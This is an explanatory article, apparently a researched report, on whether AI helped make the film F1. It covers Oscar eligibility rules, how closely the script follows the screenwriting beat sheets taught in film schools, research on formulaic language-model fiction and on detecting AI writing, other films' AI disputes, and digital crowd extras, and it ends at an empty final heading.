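On this evidence, the film-makers used AI on some shots, but it did not produce the film's pictures in place of cameras, actors and sets. The only thing AI can be shown to have made is one actor's younger face on a videotape. Even if all the uncertain shots also involved AI, its share of the film would probably still be small.

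### What the Oscars allowed

The de-aging did not make *F1* ineligible for an Oscar. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced the rule in force two months before the film's release, in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). Under the rule, generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters should consider "the degree to which a human was at the heart" of the creative work. The announcement sets no limit on the amount of AI in a film and doesn't require studios to disclose it, so the film's nomination for visual effects is not evidence of how much AI it contains.

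The Academy tightened its rules on 1 May 2026, two months before Foster spoke. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting role is eligible only if a human demonstrably performed it and consented. Scripts must be "human-authored". The Academy may also ask how a film used generative AI and what people contributed.

The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" whose Instagram account said in March that she couldn't wait to go to the Oscars, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). The rule would not obviously exclude a de-aged Pitt, because he played the part himself.

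These changes apply to films released in 2026, so they came too late for *F1*. If they had been in force a year earlier, the Academy could have asked Apple how Kruger and the others wrote the script.

The Academy has since applied its rules to a film with AI-generated visuals, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London, better known online as Gossip Goblin. London wrote the script, and some 30 to 35 people worked on the film, including voice actors and a composer. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that the Academy ruled the film ineligible for best animated feature because its definition of animation requires people to create the movement and bring the characters to life. The film is not among the 38 titles in the Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026).

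The decision left the film eligible in some categories. London's team also entered it for best director, adapted screenplay and visual effects. The film's producer, Edward Saatchi, plans to appeal against the exclusion from animation, arguing that AI was a creative tool and did not completely replace human creativity.

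## How closely F1 follows the structure taught in film schools

Foster said *F1* has "exactly" the structure people learn in school. She was largely right about the order of events but only partly right about their timing. The later turning points come about when a screenwriting teacher would expect them, but the film rushes through its opening.

### The plot

Sonny Hayes lives in a van and drives for anyone who will hire him. After he helps win the 24 Hours of Daytona, his old friend Rubén Cervantes (Javier Bardem) offers him a seat. Unless Rubén's team wins one of the nine remaining races, its investors will sell it. Sonny accepts and meets the rookie Joshua Pearce and the technical director, Kate McKenna (Kerry Condon). The story then follows the racing calendar:

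- In Britain, Sonny and Joshua race each other instead of cooperating, and both crash out.
- In Hungary, Sonny causes collisions on purpose to bring out the safety car, which slows the whole field. Joshua finishes tenth and scores the team's first point.
- At Monza, in the rain, Joshua ignores Sonny's advice to wait for the straight before overtaking. He flies off the track, his car catches fire and he misses three races.
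- In Belgium, Joshua returns more arrogant than before and forces Sonny into a crash. Kate gets the two men to play poker, and she and Sonny spend the night together.
- In Las Vegas, after an anonymous tip, the team has to remove Kate's improvements to the car. Sonny drives recklessly and crashes. Rubén discovers that Sonny's old injuries mean he could go blind or die if he keeps racing, and fires him.

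Peter Banning, a member of the team's board, then admits that he arranged Sonny's hiring to help the team fail. He offers Sonny a reward for staying away. Sonny refuses and talks Rubén into taking him back for the last race, in Abu Dhabi. During the race, Sonny gives up his own chance of winning and holds off Lewis Hamilton so that Joshua can take the lead. Hamilton and Joshua collide, and Sonny wins. He leaves the team and goes to a desert race in Baja California.

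### Acts and beats

The American teacher Syd Field set out the three-act structure in *Screenplay* (1979). Neilan's *Moving Away From the Monoplot* dates the modern screenwriting handbook from that book. Field's model script has 120 pages, with about 30 for setting up the story, 60 for the conflict and 30 for the resolution. Near the end of each of the first two acts, an event he called a plot point turns the story in a new direction. At a page a minute, a two-hour film changes direction after about half an hour and again after about an hour and a half.

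That left writers with sixty pages in the middle and little guidance on how to fill them. In *Save the Cat!* (2005), the screenwriter Blake Snyder offered a beat sheet, a template that says which turn of the plot should come at which point. It has fifteen beats, and Script Reader Pro's *Save the Cat Beat Sheet vs. Screenplay Sequences* gives the page for each in a script of 110 pages. Five of them carry most of the plot:

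- **Catalyst (page 12):** something upsets the hero's ordinary life.
- **Break into Two (page 25):** the hero commits to the adventure, and the second act begins.
- **Midpoint (page 55):** an apparent triumph or disaster raises the stakes.
- **All Is Lost (page 75):** the hero reaches the lowest point, often with a hint of death.
- **Break into Three (page 85):** the hero finds a way forward and heads for the finale.

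Snyder saw the beats as a way to plan how a character changes. Save the Cat! (2016), the business built on his method, posted a chapter in which he wrote that "we will get bored not seeing change occur," however dazzling the pyrotechnics.

Students do learn this structure in school. BMCC's *How We Tell Stories* (2025), a handout for a scriptwriting class at a community college in New York, lists the key moments a script should include, "beat by beat", starting with the opening image.

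### The film against the clock

*F1* is much longer than Snyder's model, so his page numbers have to be stretched. For a film of 155 minutes, the sum is:

minute = page × 155 ÷ 110

The catalyst on page 12 then falls at 12 × 155 ÷ 110 = 16.9, or about minute 17. But the running time includes about seven minutes of credits, according to RunPee's *Does F1*, a guide for cinema-goers, so the story takes about 148 minutes and each beat should come a little earlier.

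| Beat | Due in 155 minutes | Due in 148 minutes | Event in *F1* | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | 17 | 16 | Rubén offers Sonny the job | Within roughly the first 10 minutes |
| Break into Two | 35 | 34 | Sonny joins the team and has his first race | Joins after roughly 10 minutes; no time found for the race |
| Midpoint | 78 | 74 | Joshua crashes at Monza | No time found |
| All Is Lost | 106 | 101 | Sonny crashes in Las Vegas and loses his job | Crash at 101, or somewhat later |
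| Break into Three | 120 | 114 | Sonny returns for Abu Dhabi | About 116 |

Sonny's return for Abu Dhabi fits the structure best. plot.fyi's *Plot Summary (F1)* uses the film's subtitles to place the line in which the sport's governing body clears the team of cheating at 1:56:28. Rubén takes Sonny back at about the same point. That leaves about 31 minutes of story for the last act, compared with 34 under Snyder's proportions. The site is a fan project that seems to be partly machine-written, so its interpretations carry little weight, but anyone with a copy of the film can check the time.

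The Las Vegas crash is harder to place. The fan site Hollywood Halftime, which divides films in two as if for an interval, ends the first part with the crash at 101 minutes, exactly when Snyder's low point is due. But Dexerto's *When to take a bathroom break during F1* puts Sonny and Kate's love scene at about 100 minutes, and a nightclub scene, a nightmare and a long balcony talk come between that scene and the race. At least one of these times must be wrong. The hospital, the dismissal and Banning's offer all come between the crash and minute 116, so the crash is probably no more than about ten minutes late.

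The middle of the film has three candidates for Snyder's midpoint. Monza is an obvious disaster, but the point the team scores in Hungary is a triumph and changes what the team can hope for. plot.fyi, using a different method, chooses the confrontation after the Belgian crash, when Sonny first defends the team instead of himself. With three suitable scenes spread across the middle, one is likely to fall near the right minute.

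Snyder's beats can be fitted to many films. StudioBinder, which makes software for film productions, uses them to explain *The Matrix* (1999), which came out six years before his book. Save the Cat!, the company that continues his work, also finds them in a recent hit in its *Project Hail Mary Beat Sheet Analysis*. The match with *F1* therefore supports Foster's description but doesn't make the film unusual.

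### Where the film departs from the template

Snyder gives the hero from page 12 to page 25 to hesitate before accepting the adventure, which would be about seventeen minutes in *F1*. Sonny does most of his hesitating in one short conversation with a waitress, who asks what the decision is about if it isn't about money.

Even that scene was nearly cut. The film's editor, Stephen Mirrione, told Boris FX's interview series *Art of the Cut* that some colleagues wanted to remove it and that they held test screenings without it. They kept it because the idea returns when Sonny faces another choice, and again in Baja. Mirrione calls everything before Sonny reaches the track at Silverstone a "prologue" and says the audience has spent ten minutes with him by the time he meets the team. Ten minutes is a round figure, but even if the prologue lasts fifteen, the second act starts almost twenty minutes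 before Snyder would start it.

The short opening was deliberate. In an early draft, Rubén recruited Sonny in one long scene, probably over coffee in a hotel room. Mirrione expected to be bored cutting between their faces, so he suggested setting the conversation in the places where a man who lives in a van has to spend his time. Kosinski and "the writer" rewrote it to move from a launderette to a pinball machine, a shower and a diner, which let Mirrione cut to the pinball if the talk dragged.

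The filmmakers took longer to work out how to reveal Sonny's old injury. The first draft Mirrione read hinted at it throughout, which risked letting the audience know far more than Rubén. Later versions almost hid it, and test audiences complained that they didn't know what motivated Sonny. Producers suggested opening with the whole crash, but that turned out to be too dark. Kosinski solved the problem by mixing flashes of the crash into the dream of ocean waves that already opened the film.

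A bigger change came earlier. In a quotation that plot.fyi credits to The Hollywood Reporter, Kruger says that in one version Sonny started as the team's manager and didn't drive right away. He and his colleagues decided that the "most cinematic version" put Sonny back in the car. That made the story more conventional because the hero now faces the test himself.

Mirrione says the actors' strike gave the film-makers many extra months to examine the structure. They didn't film the last act until December 2024, six months before release. Mirrione attributes the changes he describes to particular people and to reactions at screenings.

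### Older films with the same story

Jerry Bruckheimer said of F1, "It's Rocky," in an interview with the trade site Deadline, and explained that everyone wants second chances and redemption, according to plot.fyi's *Jerry Bruckheimer (F1)*.

*Rocky* (1976) is about a small-time Philadelphia boxer, Rocky Balboa, who gets an unexpected chance to fight the heavyweight champion. Like Sonny, he has wasted his early promise, falls in love and isn't expected to win. The films differ in their timing and endings. *Rocky* spends a long time on the hero's daily life and his shy courtship of Adrian before anyone offers him the fight. He then decides he only wants to last all fifteen rounds, and he does, but he loses on points. Sonny passes a similar private test when he gives up the race for Joshua, but he also wins because of the collision, which makes the ending of *F1* more conventional.

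*Days of Thunder* (1990), which Bruckheimer also produced, is closer in its details. A team owner persuades an ageing crew chief to come out of retirement and help a gifted, reckless young driver, played by Tom Cruise. The driver feuds with a rival, is hospitalised after a crash, falls in love with his doctor and wins the Daytona 500. *F1* puts the older man in a car too and makes the rival his team-mate, but most of its other elements were already in the earlier film.

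The film *F1* most resembles may be *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022), in which an ageing pilot returns to train younger ones and clashes with one of them. Lainey Gossip notes that Kosinski, Kruger, Bruckheimer, the cinematographer and the composer all worked on both films, and finds *F1* very similar but without the "heart". Film-makers repeating their own success would explain the resemblance without any use of AI.

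### What critics said about the script

At least two reviewers had compared the film's writing to AI's before Foster did, apparently when the film came out. The Indian news site The Quint found the plot so "comfortably predictable" that one might wonder whether ChatGPT had ghostwritten it. The reviewer for Movies We Texted About compared the script to what an AI might produce if asked to combine *Top Gun: Maverick* with *Gran Turismo*, a 2023 film about a young racer and his retired mentor, but added that the review was "not accusing anyone of using AI". Both reviewers were describing how the story felt, and Foster probably was too.

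Other critics made the same complaint without mentioning AI. CinemaBlend's *F1 Review* calls Kruger's script "excessively trope-ridden and formulaic", and The Film Verdict says the film "doggedly follows the expected ups and downs" of sports stories. Dexerto's *F1 review* says the film "does everything a sports story should" but is frequently a slog. TheWrap's *‘F1 The Movie’ Review*, the harshest of them, calls the film superficial and self-important.

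Foster's second reason, the dialogue, also had support. Silver Screen Riot complains of "cheesy, monosyllabic dialogue" in which characters often state exactly what they are feeling. Top Gear's *10 of the most memorable quotes from F1 the Movie* (2025) makes the case with examples, under the subtitle "Because subtext is overrated". Several of the lines do one obvious job each:

- Rubén says that some people see Sonny as a gambling addict who lives in a van and missed his chance, which gives the audience his history.
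- A commentator explains that last place is "not where you want to be".
- Kate describes her career and mentions her "ex-husband", so viewers know that she is single.
- Sonny calls Joshua cocky and arrogant, with a lot to learn. Rubén replies that Sonny used to be all three.

Like the lines Foster described, each of these gives the audience information when they need it and adds very little else. But Top Gear's writer was choosing lines to make fun of, and ten of them can't represent a film of two and a half hours. Some are also excusable, because many viewers had never watched a Grand Prix and a commentator can explain the rules without stopping the race.

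The balcony scene in Las Vegas divided people more evenly. Sonny tells Kate that he races for rare moments of peace when no one can touch him and he feels he is flying. Dexerto's guide recommends a toilet break during this part of the film, because the audience already knows that Sonny loves to race. Mirrione found Pitt's performance "really moving", and he slowed the editing down because he thought the finale would have less emotional force without the scene. After months on the film he is hardly neutral, but his account shows that Foster was judging lines after actors, a director and an editor had worked on them.

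### Why film-makers choose a familiar story

Kosinski told The Ringer that he wanted to make "the most authentic racing film ever". He put his effort into what was new about the film, the real cars and circuits. A familiar plot leaves viewers more attention for an unfamiliar sport. Mirrione also edited the pit stops with newcomers to the sport in mind. A real stop takes less than three seconds, and his first version took seven. He eventually showed the whole procedure once, during a stop that goes wrong, and left out more of it each time after that.

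Familiar stories also seem safer when a film costs $200–300 million, the range of published estimates for *F1*. Test screenings tend to favor familiar stories too. Mirrione and Kosinski kept shortening the celebrations after the final race, and the producers, studio executives and Pitt kept asking them to put things back. Some viewers found the ending too long but liked its individual moments, so those stayed in the film.

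Some critics enjoyed the old-fashioned story. WBUR's *High-octane blockbuster 'F1' is a crowd-pleasing throwback* (2025) calls the film "hugely entertaining" and links it to the glossy blockbusters of the 1990s. Others liked the film despite its script. Pajiba calls the script "terrible" but the film "exhilarating", and doubted that *F1* would earn back its $200 million budget in cinemas. The film took more than three times that amount, although cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales. The Quint, despite its suspicion of ChatGPT, says the film accomplishes exactly what it set out to do.

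Rotten Tomatoes counts 82% of 369 reviews of *F1* as positive, along with 97% of more than 10,000 ratings from people who had bought tickets. These figures measure how many people liked the film, not how much, and a critic who despised the script could still count as positive. The National Board of Review, an American film organisation, named *F1* one of the ten best films of the year. However, none of the film's four Oscar nominations was for its writing, and the BAFTA and Golden Globe nominations listed by Hollywood Halftime don't include the script either.

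## Whether a formulaic script shows that a machine wrote it

A formulaic script is weak evidence of a machine author, because human screenwriters use the same formulas. But Foster's suggestion has some basis, since language models tend towards familiar plots and lines. Researchers have measured how strong this tendency is and how well people and software can recognise their output.

### Why language models write familiar stories

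A language model learns which continuations of a text are likely from a vast collection of human writing. In sports stories the injured hero usually comes back for the final contest, so the model gives that plot turn a high probability. It normally picks continuations at random, weighted by probability, so a stranger ending is possible but rare unless the user asks for one.

The company that builds the model then tunes it to give answers that people like. It usually shows the model examples of good answers, asks raters to compare pairs of new answers, and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how tuning often makes a model's writing less varied because raters systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives, a tendency called typicality bias.

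As a hypothetical example, suppose that before tuning, a model ends 60% of its racing stories with a victory, 30% with an honourable defeat and 10% with something stranger. If the raters' taste has the effect of squaring each probability, the results are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 78% for victory, 20% for honourable defeat and 2% for the stranger ending.

Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an experiment in which training on examples left variety intact and training on preference ratings reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three lines of the open model Olmo 3 through every stage and found that the same method's effects depended on the data.

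The sameness is easy to see in short answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They warn against making too much of such results. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. The study they were re-examining had also collected no human answers for comparison, and people might well choose a river too.

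### Model stories beside human ones

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same repetition in plots. They gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way, and had it continue the story 100 times. In Kafka's version the policeman tells him to "Give it up!" and turns away. GPT-4 never wrote anything like that. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of the continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 continuations mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

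For the main experiment, the researchers took 50 stories from an online forum and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, and had GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 write their own versions from the same prompts or opening sentences. They cut every story into short segments. For each segment, they had a model continue the story 20 times from each earlier point and measured the share of continuations that contained a similar plot turn. The segment's score is an average of the negative logarithms of those shares, with more weight given to repetition when the model has seen less of the story. A turn that recurs in ten of the 20 continuations every time scores −ln(0.5) = 0.7, and one that recurs in only one scores −ln(0.05) = 3.0. The human stories scored significantly higher than the models' in both collections, and GPT-4's continuations often repeated plot turns that LLaMA-3 had written.

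Readers can see this kind of formula only by comparing many versions. Xu and colleagues point out that a single machine-written story can seem original to a reader who hasn't seen the others, and Foster was judging a single film. Predictability also depends on the premise. Prompts that led GPT-4 to write predictable stories tended to have the same effect on people, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. An ageing champion's last chance is probably a premise that leads both people and machines to write predictable scripts.

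*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared complete stories by humans and AI models. The researchers collected 10,272 human short stories from published books, used a model to infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models. The full set had 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Another model then answered a long list of questions about each story's construction, and the researchers trained a classifier on the answers.

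Without using any features of style, the classifier scored 93.2% on a measure that takes account of both missed AI stories and false accusations. With only the questions about plot, it scored 74.5%. Some of the differences it could use were large:

| Feature of the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The hero's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
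| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The hero is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

*F1* only partly fits the AI profile. It tells most of its story in order, and its characters often explain themselves. But it has a love story and a boardroom plot alongside the racing, and Sonny wins partly through his own choices and partly because two other cars collide. Short stories are also a poor stand-in for Hollywood scripts, because a big sports film probably explains its theme more than a short story does, even when people write every word.

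Writers' complaints about model-written fiction sound much like the critics' complaints about *F1*. *Fabula* (2026) lists clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable endings among the writers' complaints, though it adds that newer models seem to write better.

Ordinary readers may not mind machine-written prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by writers from leading American writing programmes with passages by three AI models, each up to 450 words long and in the style of a well-known author. Readers judged a human passage against an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models worked from instructions and examples, 28 readers with graduate training in writing preferred the human passages for quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while 516 general readers preferred the AI passages by almost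 two to one.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. After that, even the trained readers chose the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. This shows that good writing, like clichés, can come from a person or a machine. It doesn't show that a model could sustain a film, because a 450-word passage is only two or three pages of a screenplay.

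Experiments on screenplays are harder to find. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) reports one in which a model that wrote scripts in separate steps scored 8.06 on average, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 but lower than human-written scripts, which scored 9.75. Those two models are old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model could write now. But Kosinski had filmed the last act of *F1* before either came out, and any model used for the script would have been even older.

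### How well people recognise AI writing

Experience with language models greatly affects how well people can tell whether a machine wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge short non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half using the same titles.

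Four of the judges never used models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI-written (false positives), which is close to chance. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five judges often used models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300.

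Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One expert caught only five of 30 articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none of those it wrote after the researchers told it to write more like a human.

The inexperienced judges took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. The experts looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and also noticed formulaic sentences and structures. Formulaic writing was therefore one of several useful clues for people who were good at the task.

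It isn't clear which group Foster would belong to. She knows scripts well, but the successful judges had learned from frequent use of language models, and nobody has reported that she writes with them. She also heard the script spoken by actors, while the judges could reread an article and mark the suspicious phrases.

People who call something AI-generated may be criticizing its quality rather than claiming that a machine made it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. About 4.4% of the reviews raised the possibility that AI wrote the book. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow writing. Foster's laugh and her reasons fit the second use well.

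### How well software recognises it

Early detectors often misclassified predictable human writing as AI-generated. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Several relied on how predictable the words were to a language model, and people writing in a second language often keep to common words and familiar constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now edited the essays. Foster's suggestion rests on a similar inference from formulaic writing to AI authorship.

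Newer software is far more accurate. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but other studies also found very few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 control web pages. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 26% to 45% of those rewritten by a model, depending on the field. Pangram also caught only 3% of the passages from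 Chakrabarty's further-trained ChatGPT. A flag from such a detector is strong evidence of machine writing, but the lack of a flag is much weaker evidence of a human author.

Foster complained about both the structure and the lines, which can have different authors. For *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written ones. Pangram 4, which judges wording, flagged 8% of these stories, while the researchers' own detector, which judges an outline of the text, flagged 68%. In later tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of such stories. If a model had outlined *F1* and Kruger had written the scenes himself, a detector that judges wording would probably have classed the script as human-written.

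Nobody seems to have published the results of running an AI detector on the script of *F1*. Desai and colleagues used documents that include fiction, news and student essays, but don't mention film scripts. Because *F1* is so well known, a model released in 2026 was probably trained on reviews and credits that name its writer. In a test, the model might attribute the script to a human based on that information rather than on the writing.

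### What the formula adds to the probability

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a textbook structure reveals. Suppose that machines wrote 1% of comparable scripts, that 90% of those have textbook structure, and that 60% of human scripts have it too. Among 10,000 scripts:

- Machines wrote 100, and 90 of those have textbook structure.
- People wrote 9,900, and 5,940 of those have it.
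- The probability that a machine wrote a script with textbook structure is 90 ÷ (90 + 5,940), or about 1.5%.

A formulaic structure raises the probability that a machine wrote the script from 1% to 1.5%. If a detector catches 90% of machine-written scripts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, it flags 90 machine scripts, the same number as the structure does, but only 99 human ones. The detector is better evidence only because it flags so few human scripts, and a flag raises the probability to 90 ÷ 189, or about 48%.

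The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of machine scripts with the feature ÷ share of human scripts with it)

The ratio in brackets is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 for textbook structure and 90 ÷ 1 = 90 for the detector. The 1.5 comes from invented numbers, but it matches one real measurement in *StoryScope*, where the ratio for plots that the hero's choices resolve is 69% ÷ 46% = 1.5.

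Some features of a plot would count against a machine author, and a person looking for signs of a machine can easily forget to count them. In the same collection, 21% of AI stories had subplots, compared with 43% of human ones. That ratio is about 0.49, so a subplot would lower a 1% probability that a machine wrote the story to about 0.5%. The figure doesn't apply directly to *F1*, because subplots are much more common in long films than in short stories.

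The starting probability matters too. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right about 95% of AI texts and 95% of human ones. The table adds this to the invented examples, along with the error rates of Gemini 4 Carbon on the documents that Desai and colleagues tested:

| Evidence | Probability if it starts at 1% | Probability if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook structure, in 90% of machine scripts and 60% of human ones | 1.5% | 60% |
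| Flag from a detector that catches 95%, with 5% false positives | 16% | 95% |
| Flag from a detector that catches 90%, with 1% false positives | 48% | 99% |
| Flag from a detector that catches 97%, with 0.01% false positives | 99% | 99.99% |

Even someone who initially thought that machines wrote half of all such scripts should raise their estimate that a machine wrote this one only to 60% after noticing the formula. For the basic plot of *F1*, the initial estimate should be far below 1%, because the plot was in place before ChatGPT came out. It should be somewhat higher for the dialogue written later.

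Schnell also describes a limit on how accurate any detector can be. The overlap between human and AI writing is calculated by taking, for every possible text, the probability that a person would write it or the probability that a model would, whichever is smaller, and adding up the results. If human and AI texts are equally common, even an ideal detector's error rate will be half the overlap, so an overlap of 20% means an error rate of at least 10%. The overlap for a single stock line, such as a driver telling his team that he can win, must be very large. A whole script contains far more evidence, but Foster's two general impressions are based on very little of it.

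### How people settle such accusations

Some writers admit to using AI. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who replied, "Of course I used AI," according to Rajendhran and colleagues. Three months earlier, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had faced a similar accusation. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and people mocked the magazine for relying on a chatbot. Desai and colleagues report that the author had done nothing wrong.

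The editor of *The Brutalist*, Brady Corbet's film about a Hungarian architect who goes to America, disclosed its use of AI himself. Dávid Jancsó told the trade publication RedShark News in January 2025 that he had used Respeecher, a Ukrainian AI program that alters voices, on Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian lines. The actors had worked with a dialect coach, and the team had tried replacing some of the Hungarian with other actors' voices, according to Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry* (2025). Jancsó, a native speaker, then fed his own voice into the program to correct particular sounds. "Most of their Hungarian dialogue has a part of me talking in there," he said, according to The A.V. Club's *Machines triumph over art once again*.

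Corbet confirmed this, but said in a statement reproduced in No Film School's *How Did 'The Brutalist' Utilize AI in Post Production?* that the actors' performances were "completely their own" and that the team had used Respeecher only in editing the Hungarian dialogue. Futurism reported that Corbet had confirmed the use of generative AI for the architectural drawings near the end of the film, while other accounts said that artists drew them by hand. Brody won the Oscar for best actor that March.

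Viewers suspected that AI had been used in *Stop! That! Train!*, a disaster comedy starring RuPaul and other drag performers. An early reviewer on Letterboxd thought some shots looked AI-made and noted that the credits listed an effects company called Acme AI, according to an article from Duke University. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the film opened, its director, Adam Shankman, replied on Instagram that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI" and that human hands had made every shot. TheWrap's *‘Stop! That! Train!’ Director Adam Shankman Denies Use of Generative AI* (2026) suggested that the company might have done previsualization or similar work.

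Shankman had given a different account before his denial, in an interview that Xtra published afterwards as *‘Stop! That! Train!’ director Adam Shankman says the movie used AI*. He said that the view through the train's windows was "mostly AI" and that AI had made one or two shots of the train. On 10 June the distributor, Bleecker Street, gave Xtra a narrower account, saying the effects team had used AI three times, once to change the angle of real footage outside the windows in one shot and twice to fit the computer-made train into "frames" of real footage.

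Part of Shankman's denial may be literally true, because a person can have "conceived" a shot that AI then produced. His statement that human hands made every shot is harder to reconcile with the interview. How much AI the film contains is also still unclear, since "mostly" suggests far more than the distributor's single window shot.

Some critics had good reasons for their suspicions. Gloria Cook, who works in post-production, had pointed out that the number of windows on the train was inconsistent in the trailer. She also noticed that the credits listed 26 compositors (artists who combine images) but no computer graphics artists. The A.V. Club took the later statements as confirmation that she was right. Those statements confirm that the film-makers used AI, but not that it caused the inconsistent windows.

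Jancsó had done the work himself, and Cook could point to errors on screen and names in the credits. Foster offered nothing so specific about *F1*. For a script, the equivalent evidence would be dated drafts, records of chatbot use or an account from one of the writers. The draft that Hamilton and Kruger went over together and the early ones that Mirrione read would show how the dialogue developed, if anyone released them.

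## Copied extras and what they are paid

Foster's most concrete claim about jobs was that studios save money by copying extras. "We're getting rid of a lot of jobs," she told Lynton. According to Saperstein, she hoped that unions would tell any studio wanting to use an actor 20 times that "you're going to pay him 20 times", which she thought would be fair.

SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, also represents extras. In 2023 and again in the spring of 2026, it bargained with the studios over copying extras. Foster spoke afterward, on the last day of the 2023 contract.

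### How film-makers multiply a crowd

The simplest way to copy extras is tiling. The crew fixes the camera in place, films a group of extras in one block of seats, then moves them to the next block and films them again, perhaps in different hats and coats. An artist then joins the pieces into one picture of a full stand. During the actors' strike of 2023, LAist's *Movie Extras Worry They'll Be Replaced By AI* reported that Apple had filled a stadium with what looked like 26,000 people using only 20 extras, which is 1,300 copies of each. The article calls this tiling but also mentions digital doubles. Moving 20 people 1,300 times would be impractical, so artists must have repeated the figures by computer.

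A studio can also scan its extras to make digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's face, body or voice that artists can use in scenes the performer did not play. Alexandria Rubalcaba, an extra on the Disney series *WandaVision*, told LAist that she stood in front of a bank of cameras for about 15 minutes, moving her hands and looking scared or surprised on request. Nobody told her whether Disney would use the result. Another extra, Dom Lubsey, was first scanned in 2019, on the set of a racing film.

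Artists can instead build people who don't exist. They make a stock of bodies, clothes and movements, and software combines these into thousands of different figures. The makers of *The Lord of the Rings* and *Game of Thrones* filled battlefields this way. Film-makers also mix the methods. Backstage's *What Background Actors Need to Know About AI Scanning* mentions tiling and scanning for the battles in *Game of Thrones*.

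The newest method is to use generative AI to produce a picture or video of a full stand, so nobody has to film extras or build figures. In the opinion column *AI-Generated Background Actors*, McAndrew calls this an emerging way to cut costs. It is unclear how much the big studios use it.

Tiling, scanning and computer-generated crowds were in use before ChatGPT came out. The copying Foster complained about therefore mostly predates the technology Lynton asked her about, although AI may make it cheaper.

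### The spectators in F1

Many of the spectators in *F1* are digital. The production often filmed in the week after a race, when the grandstands were empty, and Framestore added the crowds later. Its artists worked from photographs of crowds at race weekends and from performance capture, which records a person's movements and expressions so that a digital figure can repeat them.

The crowds had to match real race footage, so each circuit needed its own mix of shirts, flags and team colours. Nicolas Chevallier, a Framestore supervisor, told VFX Voice that each mix was "like a recipe", with set amounts of orange and red and fans of the same team sitting together. His team watched shots of real spectators scratching their heads and putting on sunglasses, which he compared to a social study. Benning reports that ILM also filled empty stands and added a crowd in period clothes to Sonny's old crash,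 which the production had filmed at Brands Hatch in England.

The digital spectators are conventional computer animation guided by recorded human performances, with no reported use of generative AI. It is less clear whether any of them is a copy of a particular person. Framestore says it used "digital doubles", a term that often means such copies, but its description of the work fits invented figures better. Nobody seems to have reported who performed the movements or what they were paid.

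These spectators probably didn't put many extras out of work. In shots from the race weekends, the stands held real fans who had bought tickets. Filling the same stands on an ordinary weekday would have meant hiring thousands of people, and the production would more likely have kept the stands out of the shot. Digital crowds put more extras out of work in scenes set in a ballroom or a street market, where the realistic alternative is to hire 50 people.

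### What the 2023 contract gives an extra

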